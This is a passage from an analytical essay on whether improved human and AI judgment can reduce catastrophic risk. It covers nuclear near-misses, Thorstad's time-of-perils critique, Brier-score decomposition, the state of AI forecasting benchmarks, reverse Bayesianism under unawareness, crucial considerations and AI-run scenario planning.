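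Another problem with this approach is that if "wisdom" just means whatever keeps the risk of catastrophe down, the fourth premise is true by definition. The premise then gives no reason to think that humbler experts or an AI adviser would make anyone safer. Cotton-Barratt's definition, which identifies wisdom by the large errors it prevents, has the same problem.

The handling of nuclear crises is a more concrete test. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In Ord's account to the Future of Life Institute, the captain ordered his crew to fire the torpedo and the political officer agreed. On any other submarine in the flotilla, that would have been enough to launch it, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked the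 captain out of it. Ord adds that the captain might have changed his mind anyway.

Governments did learn from the crisis. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. But it is hard to tell how much safer such measures have made the world. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 64 years since the crisis. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding it for that long would have been 53 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would have been 94 per cent. The peaceful record is therefore less than twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one, and luck remains a reasonable explanation. Tegmark counts more than a dozen occasions on which the world came close to accidental nuclear war.

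People's judgment has plainly improved where mistakes are survivable, as with cars and fires. People can also learn about larger dangers from near misses. For example, if a technician at the health minister's laboratory caught the altered virus and infected nobody else, other laboratories could tighten their procedures. The second premise is therefore most plausible for dangers that come with little warning, where the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal.

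### Thorstad's critique

Thorstad questions whether growing wisdom could reduce risk far enough and soon enough. He argues against the view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, which many people hold partly because they think the risk is high. In the simple model, high risk shortens the expected future, so even permanent reductions are less valuable. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, permanently cutting it by a tenth, to 18 per cent, is worth only five-ninths of a century.

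He thinks the best defence of the view is Sagan's idea of a "time of perils", a dangerous period that humanity either fails to survive or leaves for lasting safety. If risk will soon fall to almost nothing, surviving this century makes an enormous future possible. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk during the dangerous period is 20 per cent a century.

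| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The large values depend on a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for the weekend, she should try hard to survive it. If it lasts all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she might as well enjoy the time she has.

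Thorstad complains that neither Sagan nor Ord explains much about what becoming wise involves or why it should happen soon. He quotes Bostrom's suggestion that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century as prejudices fade and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad finds this reasonable but far too modest to reduce risk enough, since even the middle row of the table requires risk to fall two-hundredfold.

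He then considers Ord's "civilizational virtues", which are traits that humanity as a whole could have even if its individual members didn't. One is unity. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people has reason to care about 5 per cent of the victims of a global catastrophe, so uniting the world would increase concern at most twentyfold. Another is patience. Some governments have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, and Thorstad accepts that such reforms have drawn more attention to climate change. But he expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

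The point about unity seems too pessimistic. A united world would care about more of the victims, and it would also have no rival countries to build weapons against. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that the problem would not be very hard if humanity were a single player. Part of the danger comes from rivalry, so unity might reduce risk by much more than a factor of twenty.

Thorstad also published his argument online as *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, where readers raised several objections. One reader listed ways in which risk could fall almost to zero within a few centuries, including cheap detection of dangerous germs and AI systems that enforce treaties indefinitely. The reader added that nobody has to be sure of this. If there is only a one in ten chance that the future looks like the bottom left of the table, and risk otherwise stays at 20 per cent forever,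 cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth about 16 centuries.

Another reader objected to treating the centuries as independent. If experts expected a basketball team to win 30 per cent of its games and it wins most of them, the team was probably better than they thought. Similarly, if humanity survives the next 79 centuries, the risk was probably lower than it now seems, and the 80th century is likely to be fairly safe.

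These replies weaken Thorstad's case against a very large future, but they give less support to the power-wisdom argument. Most routes to safety on the first reader's list depend on technology, and people would need good judgment mainly to survive until that technology arrives. Thorstad also deliberately leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, so his doubts about wisdom apply to people and institutions without AI advisers.

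Supporters of better judgment don't need astronomical values to make their case. Halving a one-in-six risk for this century alone would be worth half a century of human life, an excellent return on almost any research budget. But Thorstad shows that they can't take the much larger figures for granted.

### Incentives

Bad incentives may cause more of the danger than bad judgment does. Two countries might each fund risky virus research because each expects the other to do so, even though both health ministers understand the world would be safer if neither did. Tegmark credits this diagnosis to Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, who calls such situations bad Nash equilibria, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. In 1924 Russell had already blamed rivalry between nations, and Thorstad notes that each country would prefer others to pay for safety that benefits everyone.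 Better advice to either minister would not solve this problem. Ord answers that wisdom includes the ability to decide well together, so treaties and international institutions count as part of it. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it means an adviser to one minister can supply only a small part of the wisdom the argument calls for.

### Decades of change in a few years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could soon make the problem much worse. They think AI systems that can replace human researchers will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To show what that would be like, they imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. At that speed, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the start of the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis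 lasts 31 hours, and Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing.

If everything sped up equally, including human thought, the same events would just happen sooner. The danger is that people and institutions would not keep up. For them, it would be like living through the last century at its normal speed while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis and believed that his government would have chosen a much riskier course if forced to decide within 24 hours.

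This version of the argument can hold even if people's judgment is slowly improving. With a tenth of the time, they would make worse decisions and learn less from each new technology before the next one appeared. If risk comes with new inventions and not simply with the passing of time, a century's worth of it could arrive in ten years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot leave all these problems to a future superintelligence, because some decisions will come before it exists. Their proposals include using AI to augment human judgment and automate parts of it, with tools that help people work out what is true, make deals and get advice on decisions. They want people to start building and testing these tools now, so that the tools are in wide use when change speeds up. The tools for making deals could partly address the problem of incentives by helping rival countries find terms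 that both prefer to a race.

They also accept that even superintelligent advisers would have to wait for people to think and for institutions to follow their timetables. During the Covid pandemic, a key American meeting on authorising the Pfizer vaccine was held almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because regulators have to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. An AI adviser could have analysed the results in an afternoon, but holding the meeting that quickly would have required someone to change the notice rule beforehand.

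## Why a well-calibrated forecast may not improve a decision

A forecaster can earn an excellent score and still lead a health minister to the wrong choice, partly because of how people score forecasts and partly because the minister's questions differ from the ones forecasters answer. Forecasting nonetheless seems like the obvious place to start improving judgment with AI, because the best systems already do it about as well as the best people and anyone can check the results.

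### Calibration and resolution

The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines it as the mean of (oᵢ − pᵢ)², where pᵢ is the forecast probability for question i and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. Suppose an event has probability p and the forecaster states q. The expected score is:

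p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when q equals p.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts, which *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses to evaluate AI forecasters. Put all forecasts of the same probability into one group. Group k contains nₖ forecasts of pₖ, and the event happens in a fraction ōₖ of those cases. Across all N questions it happens in a fraction ō, the base rate. Then:

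Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − ōₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term, reliability, measures calibration error and is zero if ōₖ = pₖ in every group. The second term, resolution, grows as the groups' frequencies move away from the base rate. It is subtracted because it improves the score. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the events.

Suppose that 10 of a country's 100 laboratories have an accident in a year. Eight of them are among the 20 laboratories with old equipment, and two are among the other 80. Three forecasters predicted each laboratory's chance of an accident.

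| Forecaster | Old equipment | Other laboratories | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Ben | 40% | 2.5% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |
| Carla | 20% | 7.5% | 0.0100 | 0.0225 | 0.0775 |

Anna always states the base rate, so she is perfectly calibrated but gives every laboratory the same probability. If the minister has enough inspectors for only 20 laboratories, Anna's forecasts don't help the minister choose which ones to inspect. Carla is badly calibrated, but the minister would send inspectors to the same laboratories using her forecasts as using Ben's. An analyst could also correct Carla's forecasts after noticing that accidents happened in 40 per cent of the cases to which she gave a 20 per cent chance. That kind of correction would not help Anna distinguish between laboratories.

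Superforecasters, people with some of the best records in forecasting tournaments, owe much of their success to better discrimination, the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, superforecasters did this as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

Language models tend to make a mistake like Carla's. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater and reports that models make forecasts too close to 50 per cent, for example by giving 60 per cent to an event whose true chance is 85 per cent. The system corrects this with Platt scaling, a formula that moves forecasts away from 50 per cent.

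### A rare disaster

Suppose the minister's laboratory could install a second airtight barrier for £5 million. Without it, there is a 1 per cent chance this year of an escape that would cost £1,000 million. The barrier would eliminate this risk. If the chance of an escape without the barrier is p, the average loss without it is p × £1,000 million. The barrier is therefore worth buying if p is above 5/1,000, or 0.5 per cent, which is the minister's decision threshold.

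At the true probability of 1 per cent, the expected loss is 10 million, so she should buy the barrier. If her forecaster instead estimates 0.1 per cent, the expected loss appears to be only 1 million, and she decides against it.

The error barely changes the forecaster's expected score. If the true probability is 1 per cent, a forecast of 1 per cent has an expected Brier score of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. A mistaken forecast of 0.1 per cent adds only (0.001 − 0.01)², or 0.000081. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* gives 2024 scores of 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.121 for the general public on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of AI forecasters. The gap between those two scores is about 300 times the amount added by the mistaken forecast.

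A forecast of 1.9 per cent would have had the same expected score as the mistaken one but led to the right choice. A forecast of 10 per cent would also have led to the right choice, although its extra penalty is a hundred times larger. The Brier score is proportional to the average loss among people who have equal amounts at stake and whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. This mistake would lead only those with thresholds between 0.1 and 1 per cent to choose wrongly, and they make up 0.9 per cent of the group.

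The difference between the two forecasts' scores would also take a long time to notice. It varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.0018, which is 22 times the average difference. Someone comparing average scores would need about 3,800 resolved questions of this kind for an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

An auditor who already distrusted the forecast of 0.1 per cent could do better by counting disasters. If the forecast were right, the chance of two or more disasters in 300 cases would be less than 4 per cent. If the true probability were 1 per cent, the chance would be about 80 per cent. But a country with ten such laboratories, each giving one case a year, would need 30 years to collect 300 cases.

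Correcting forecasts for hedging could make this problem worse. For example, doubling the logarithm of the odds would turn 60 per cent into 69 per cent, but 1 per cent into 0.01 per cent. A developer who chose this correction because it improved scores on ordinary questions might never notice that it weakened warnings about disasters.

### Questions that don't match the decision

Even a perfect forecast can be about the wrong thing. The minister wants to know whether funding the virus research would make a pandemic more likely, so she might ask for the chance of a pandemic if she funds it and the chance if she doesn't. The Astral Codex Ten post on the forecasting agenda explains why such conditional forecasts may not measure an action's effect.

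Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that officials find a dangerous flu strain in birds. If they do, there is an 80 per cent chance that the minister funds the research and a 10 per cent chance of a pandemic. If they don't, the chance of funding is 10 per cent and the chance of a pandemic is 1 per cent. The research has no effect on whether a pandemic happens. A forecaster who calculated correctly would still give a 7 per cent chance of a pandemic if the minister funds the research and about 1.5 per cent if she doesn't. The research would look very dangerous, but only because the minister is more likely to fund it when officials have found a dangerous strain.

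Asking about each situation separately solves the problem in this example, because the chance of a pandemic is then the same with or without the research. Forecasting Research Institute experts told Astral Codex Ten that a causal forecast is basically a combination of these conditional forecasts. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works. To test whether AI can tell causal questions from conditional ones, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and compare the outcomes. Forecasters can't rerun real events this way, so they still have to know which conditions matter.

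Yes-or-no questions also leave out the size of losses. In a 2013 paper, Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock distinguished predictions that are either right or wrong from real exposures, where the harm depends on how large the event is. Suppose two laboratories each have a 2 per cent chance of an infection. At the first, an infection always costs 10 million pounds. At the second, one infection in a hundred starts a pandemic that costs 1 trillion pounds. The expected losses are 200,000 pounds and about 200 million pounds, even though the forecasts and their Brier scores are identical. Asking for a range of losses would help only if the range included very unlikely outcomes. The pandemic has a probability of 0.02 per cent, so a range that stopped at the 99th percentile would exclude it.

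A forecast can also answer a precise question that differs from the one that matters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of a system from the company FutureSearch. The writer wanted to know whether a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections would succeed, but forecasters need precise questions, so he asked whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system gave a 7 per cent chance for the United States. One reason was that the country does not routinely count colds, which could make even a real fall hard to verify. The 7 per cent therefore partly reflects gaps in record-keeping, which have no bearing on whether the project would prevent illness. The forecast also doesn't estimate whether a donor's money would help, or how valuable a 25 per cent reduction would be.

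Finally, a forecast can change the event it describes. Pérez-Ortiz (2024) warns in *From Prediction to Foresight* that forecasts may fulfil themselves by influencing officials, markets or the public. A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. If the minister closes a laboratory because a forecaster gives it a 30 per cent chance of an accident, no accident will happen and the forecaster will get a Brier score of 0.09. A colleague who had said 1 per cent would get 0.0001, and lower scores are better. The organisers could avoid penalising the useful forecast by asking what would happen if the minister did nothing, but they would have to cancel the question once she acted, so the forecasts that changed her mind would never count towards anyone's record.

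### How good AI forecasting is now

The near-tie between professional forecasters and the best bots in summer 2026 followed a sharp improvement by the bots. Wilson reports all six Metaculus comparisons so far. The bots scored −11.3 points a question against the professionals in the third quarter of 2024, then −8.9 and −17.7 in the next two comparisons. Their score reached its lowest point in the second quarter of 2025 and rose to −1.25 in spring 2026. The change from spring to summer is too small to distinguish from chance. Adding more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

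Results on ForecastBench are similar. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market and platform questions, which often concern one-off events.

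The institute said that the results were more consistent with parity than with AI being better. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects more forcefully that AI systems keep improving while the human results are not updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. The institute planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

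Another problem is that, on half its questions, ForecastBench shows entrants, including the humans, a market price or crowd forecast from ten days before their own forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score an entrant would get by repeating that figure. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters did when Dominus tested them alone, which he considered fair because other people had already singled them out.

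ForecastBench also runs some models itself, without the tools that outside teams add. On an index where always answering 50 per cent scores 50, these models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.93. A system that can search for information should do much better than these basic models, but its score on questions with market prices may still overstate how well it would advise the minister, because her question about the laboratory has no market price to copy.

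Beating a busy market is harder still because its prices are usually almost perfectly calibrated, so a forecaster can gain only through better resolution. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) expect the possible improvement in the Brier score to be about 0.01 to 0.03. Alur and colleagues tested Bridgewater's system on 1,610 questions from such markets. It did slightly worse than the market, but combining the two forecasts outperformed the market alone, so the system had found some information traders had missed.

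Good average results can also hide weakness in one subject. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Some experts think these misses amount to a single large mistake, because different AI abilities tend to improve together. Others suspect that starting from historical base rates works badly in this field. Either way, a minister planning for AI should trust these forecasters less than their tournament results suggest. There is also little evidence about forecasts decades ahead, and the one study Astral Codex Ten mentions, on forecasts over 25 years, tested only human forecasters.

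The best AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters, and much faster, at answering short-term questions that somebody has already written clearly. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. But he finds that AI forecasters sometimes are overconfident, misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

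### Forecasts on request

Forethought's design for "ambient superforecasting", which provides forecasts on request, starts from a question in ordinary language. If the minister types "Is this laboratory safe?", the system first looks for precise versions, such as whether a worker will have a confirmed infection within five years or whether the regulator will suspend the licence. It selects a few, perhaps after asking her which she prefers.

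A specialised forecasting system then estimates a probability for each version. It bases each estimate on reference classes, meaning groups of similar past cases, and on other evidence it finds, possibly including her private documents. Finally, the system summarises the results in a form that suits her and explains how the precise questions may differ from what she had in mind. It might also warn her if its record on similar questions is poor, suggest related questions, and show which disagreements cause forecasts to vary.

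This would help with substituted questions, since the minister would at least know about the substitution. It would not give her the decision threshold, though, unless someone supplied the costs. Forethought considers a basic version already feasible but acknowledges that language models often fail to detect when a question is unfamiliar. Base rates also help least with some of the most important questions. Because people might trust the tool too much, Forethought wants the tool's developers to publish where it performs well and poorly.

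Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* introduces Autocast, a Metaculus tool that will forecast almost any question. He and the company's director of product asked it about a war between the United States and China, and about whether AI would kill 80 per cent of humanity by 2100. A user can get an answer to the second question as easily as to one about next month's election, but nobody will be able to score the 2100 forecast for decades.

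### Whether forecasts change decisions

Most accounts of organisations using AI forecasts come from the companies that sell them. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the British firm Mantic gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government. Mantic's co-founder says some customers use its forecasts when making trades. These accounts suggest demand, but none describes a trial that measured the effect on decisions. Such a trial would have to give forecasts to some teams and withhold them from others, then compare what they did.

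Trading results come closest to showing that better forecasts improve decisions. According to the Hindustan Times, FutureSearch had increased a 100,000-dollar portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi by 6 per cent since June, and one of Preseen's developers had turned 35 dollars into 1.94 million in seven months. The second result was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and some of the most successful traders in any large market will have been lucky. Trading is also an unusually easy case, because a contract pays a fixed amount if an event happens. Its price therefore sets the probability above which buying is worthwhile, and the trader knows the possible loss in advance. A trader with a better probability can act on it immediately, but the minister would still need to work out her options and the possible harm from each.

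*Telling the Future* suggests that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than making them accurate. Decision-makers often don't know what to do with the probability of a single outcome. They also need to understand why it is likely, what would make it more or less likely, and how the alternatives compare. Asking human forecasters all this is often too slow and expensive, whereas an AI system could answer dozens of follow-up questions before a meeting. If this is right, AI could help decision-makers most by making such answers faster and cheaper to get, even if its forecasts were no more accurate than a good human's.

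Officials may also have reasons to ignore good forecasts. A minister who has publicly promised to support the laboratory will find it awkward to buy an expensive barrier, whatever the forecast probability. Forethought points out that a useful tool needs someone inside the organisation who is willing to risk their reputation for it.

### Better feedback and better scores

Clear feedback still gives forecasting a large advantage over the other parts of judgment. Forethought notes that developers can train a system on its own record and learn which kinds of question it handles well. They can also give it only information from before a past event, change its instructions and see how its forecast changes. The Hindustan Times points out that a human forecaster can't forget an outcome and start again.

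Such feedback is a good reason to work on forecasting first. A developer may reasonably prefer a smaller improvement they can measure to a larger one they can't. But training improves whatever the score rewards, and in the earlier example, getting the laboratory's risk right barely improves the Brier score.

One solution is to weight questions by what is at stake. If a judge multiplies the score on the laboratory question by 1,000, the mistaken forecast's extra penalty rises to 0.081, which gives a developer a reason to correct it. The judge has to fix the weight beforehand, because if it applied only when a disaster happened, someone who believed the chance was 1 per cent would get the best expected score by saying 91 per cent. Weighting also multiplies the random variation by 1,000, so detecting the error would still take just as many cases. And somebody has to decide how much each question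 matters, which requires the kind of judgment that a forecasting score was supposed to avoid.

A logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes heavily, because the penalty is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Under this score, the mistaken forecast of 0.1 per cent has an expected penalty 25 per cent higher than the correct one, compared with 0.8 per cent higher under the Brier score. The logarithmic score would therefore be a better training target for rare disasters. But someone comparing average scores would still need about 2,100 cases for the same chance of noticing the error, because disasters would remain rare.

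The other main proposal is to ask several smaller questions that bear on the large one. For instance, an escape might require three things to happen: a technician is exposed to the virus during the year (20 per cent), nobody notices (20 per cent), and the technician infects someone outside (25 per cent). The probability of an escape is then 1 per cent, so a forecaster whose estimates multiply to 0.1 per cent must have underestimated at least one step by a factor of more than two.

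Suppose the forecaster wrongly gives the first step a probability of 9.3 per cent instead of 20. About 70 yearly laboratory records would have an 80 per cent chance of revealing the error, and ten laboratories could provide them in seven years. Mistakes about the later steps would take longer to find, because those steps can be observed only after someone has been exposed. The method also misses any route to an escape that nobody has listed.

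Clusters of questions may be even less informative about dangers with no precedent. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks to humanity, including nuclear war and AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked their forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. That gives no reason to prefer either group's estimates of the long-term risks. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, it might only have been better at predicting the next three years.

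## Finding the questions and possibilities nobody listed

A whole decision can leave something out, just as a list of the ways a virus could escape can. The minister may have good probabilities for everything on her officials' list and still choose badly because the list is incomplete.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and unawareness

In a decision under risk, the minister knows the possible outcomes and has a probability for each. Under deep uncertainty, she knows the outcomes, but her experts can't agree on the probabilities. One might put the chance that somebody misuses a published method at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent. Under unawareness, nobody has mentioned misuse, so she gives it no probability at all.

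The standard economic theory of choice, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, assumes that people are aware of every possible act and consequence, so new information can only shorten their list of possibilities (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021, *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*). But people also discover new acts (such as fracking), new consequences (such as AIDS) and new links between acts and consequences they already knew about.

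*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives an example of a missing link. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but it didn't occur to them that the bowls were causing the fever.

Suppose the minister has to choose between funding the virus research and building vaccine factories. Her officials list three possible results of the research but forget a fourth, that somebody misuses the published method. The table gives the net benefit of each choice in millions of pounds. The factories have the same net benefit whatever the research would have led to.

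| | Useful finding | No finding | Escape | Method misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on the officials' list | 30% | 69% | 1% | not listed |
| Probability after somebody adds misuse | 29.4% | 67.6% | 0.98% | 2% |
| Fund the research | +200 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Build the factories | +35 | +35 | +35 | +35 |

On the original list, the research has an expected value of 60 − 10 = 50 million, which is more than the factories. Adding a 2 per cent chance of misuse lowers its value to 29 million, which is less than the factories. A more accurate estimate of the chance of an escape would not have helped much. Even if that chance had been zero, the research would still have looked better than the factories on the original list, and the officials would have been more confident in the wrong answer.

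### Extending probabilities to new possibilities

The second row of probabilities follows a rule that Karni and Vierø call reverse Bayesianism. When a person becomes aware of something new, she takes probability from the old possibilities in proportion, so that their relative likelihoods stay the same. If p is her old probability and p′ her new one, then for any two events E and F on the original list:

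p′(E)/p′(F) = p(E)/p(F)

If the new possibility gets a probability of δ, the probability of each old one is multiplied by (1 − δ), so a useful finding is still 30 times as likely as an escape, as it was before anyone thought of misuse. This is called reverse Bayesianism because it reverses ordinary Bayesian updating, in which a person who rules out a possibility scales up the rest in proportion. If the minister later ruled out misuse, she would return to her original probabilities.

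The argument for the rule is that merely hearing about a fourth outcome gives her no information about how the first three compare. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from a similar assumption about preferences, that learning of new possibilities should not change how a person ranks her options when she considers only the original possibilities.

The rule doesn't supply a value for δ, as its inventors acknowledge, and the minister's decision depends on it. Funding the research is better only if 50(1 − δ) − 1,000δ is more than 35, so δ must be below about 1.4 per cent. She can use reverse Bayesianism to adjust the other three columns, but not to decide whether she should change her mind.

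The rule can also leave open how a new danger relates to old ones. Suppose the minister thinks an old laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of a leak and a new one can't leak. She then learns that the new one has a 2 per cent chance of a leak. The chance that both leak could be anything from zero to 2 per cent. Chakravarty and colleagues show that the missing probabilities follow if the acts are statistically independent, which here would make the chance of two leaks 0.2 per cent. But if both laboratories bought the same faulty filters, assuming independence would understate the chance that both leak.

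A discovery may also bring evidence about the original possibilities. If the minister hears about misuse because a foreign group has already copied an earlier method, she also learns that such methods work, which should make a useful finding more likely relative to no finding. *Reverse Bayesianism* doesn't fit this case. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives a more general rule that lets a person extend her list and rule some things out at the same time. The rule reduces to reverse Bayesianism when the discovery rules nothing out.

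A careful minister might also expect surprises. *Unforeseen Evidence* describes reserving one event for everything not yet understood and dividing it up as discoveries arrive. Karni and Vierø (2016) go further and model a person who has beliefs about how likely she is to discover an unknown consequence, and who assigns a value to consequences that she can't describe and that may not exist. An adviser could add a column headed "something else" to the table, but would have to guess what to put in it unless the ministry had kept its old lists. If 40 of the last 200 approved projects had produced a serious result that was on nobody's list, 20 per cent would be a reasonable first estimate.

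### Crucial considerations

Nick Bostrom uses the term "crucial consideration" for an idea that would overturn a person's view of what to do, not merely adjust it. The minister might meet several in a row. The research could speed up a vaccine, so she should fund it. But the method could be misused, so she shouldn't. A rival country will do the same work in a worse laboratory unless she offers to share hers, so perhaps she should fund it after all. But sharing would teach dangerous skills to more people, so perhaps she shouldn't.

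She has no particular reason to think that the fourth consideration is the last. This leads to the worry that advice about the distant future is arbitrary, because it depends on where the adviser happened to stop thinking. A simple model shows how serious this could be. Suppose n considerations remain undiscovered and each has an independent chance f of reversing the recommendation. Today's recommendation is right if the number of reversals is even, which has the probability:

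(1 + (1 − 2f)ⁿ)/2

If three considerations remain undiscovered and each has a 30 per cent chance of reversing the recommendation, the recommendation has a 53 per cent chance of being right, barely better than a coin toss. Finding one of the three and acting on it raises this only to 58 per cent. An AI adviser that was good but not thorough might therefore improve long-range advice very little. But if each consideration has only a 10 per cent chance of reversing it, today's recommendation has a 76 per cent chance of being right, and people may be justified in acting on it.

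Nobody knows which case is more realistic. The most obvious considerations tend to come up first, which is some reason to expect later ones to reverse fewer decisions. The worry also matters less when the main effects come soon and people can observe them, as when a government stocks vaccine for next winter. And the worry doesn't make all options equal. A minister who expects to change her mind has a reason to prefer a choice she can undo, such as a year's delay, and to spend some of that year looking for what she has missed.

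### Advice on what to ask

Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley, who won one of the smaller prizes in the 2024 essay competition, designed an adviser for this search. According to AI Impacts' summary, they observe that governments have been slow to adopt advanced AI, partly because of doubts about its reliability. They then suppose that developers gradually fix the known faults, such as invented facts, systematic bias and misleading accounts of how a model reached its answer, and ask what would still separate a good government adviser from a poor one. They answer that a good adviser should also deal with the questions people should have asked but didn't.

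They want institutions that already advise governments, such as the American research organisation RAND, to build these systems and expand them as data accumulates and AI improves. At first the systems would mostly summarise and clarify what human experts think. Later they would guide and reframe the experts' discussions, and eventually they might largely replace those discussions.

If the minister asked such a system for the chance of an escape, it would answer and then point out that she hadn't asked who could read the results. This ability is modest but useful. The last stage looks riskier because human experts are the people most likely to notice what the system has left out. Linh Chi Nguyen, one of the judges, agreed that governments should adopt cheap tools for better decisions, but thought the essay wasn't very novel or concrete enough to make such tools much easier to build.

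### Simulating plans

An adviser can also look for missing possibilities by working through what would happen. In a prize-winning essay, Rudolf Laine explains why this is hard to do by brute force. A plan with eight steps and ten options at each step has 100 million versions, so a planner has to ignore most of them. Experience helps planners decide which to ignore, and governments at war simplify further by thinking about allies and fronts instead of individual divisions. Because there is little relevant experience with something as new as advanced AI, Laine suggested, according to AI Impacts' summary, that people use AI to help with simulation. A planner may know enough about how officials, companies and armies behave to work out where an untried strategy would lead. War games already do this and sometimes turn up options that surprise the players, but they take a lot of skilled people's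 time.

Forethought has sketched an automated version called "scenario planning on tap". The user describes a situation and something she might do about it, and the system then works in stages:

1. It fills in the set-up. Where a detail is open, the user can pick an option, write her own, or tell the system to try several.
2. It identifies the main actors and forces, and does background research on them if necessary.
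3. It moves forward in time. Language models decide what each actor does, as players do in a role-playing game, and a "game master" judges what effect these decisions and the background forces have.
4. It repeats the scenario hundreds of times.
5. It analyses the runs, reports how often each important outcome occurred and why, and lets the user ask what would change if she acted differently.

The system could also search for turning points, where a small change would swing the outcome, and for unlikely scenarios with very large effects. In the minister's case, it might find that misuse is common in runs where the laboratory publishes its full method and rare in runs where it publishes only the result. She could then fund the research on condition that the laboratory withholds the method, an option that wasn't on her list.

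Forethought thinks developers could build a basic version now, and that even an unvalidated tool could help people consider more possibilities than they otherwise would. Its percentages would be harder to trust, because nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Developers can try backtesting or compare the results with expert opinion, but a coherent story may still have little to do with how the world works. Forethought has a similar concern about a tool that would suggest explanations for what governments and companies are doing, because plausible theories are easy to produce and public information may not show which is correct.

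The game master is the weakest part of the design, because every run depends on its judgment. Suppose it assumes that laboratory inspectors catch 90 per cent of faults, when they really catch half. In the simulation, they will miss 10 per cent of faults instead of 50, so it will show a fifth as many accidents as it should. Repeating the scenario four hundred times would make this figure more precise but wouldn't correct it. Extra runs do help with rare events that the simulation allows, since an event that happens once in a thousand runs has only a 26 per cent chance of appearing in 300, but they can't help with events that the game master never lets happen. Better forecasting might help with those, and Forethought suggests using forecasters' estimates to keep the game master's judgments realistic.

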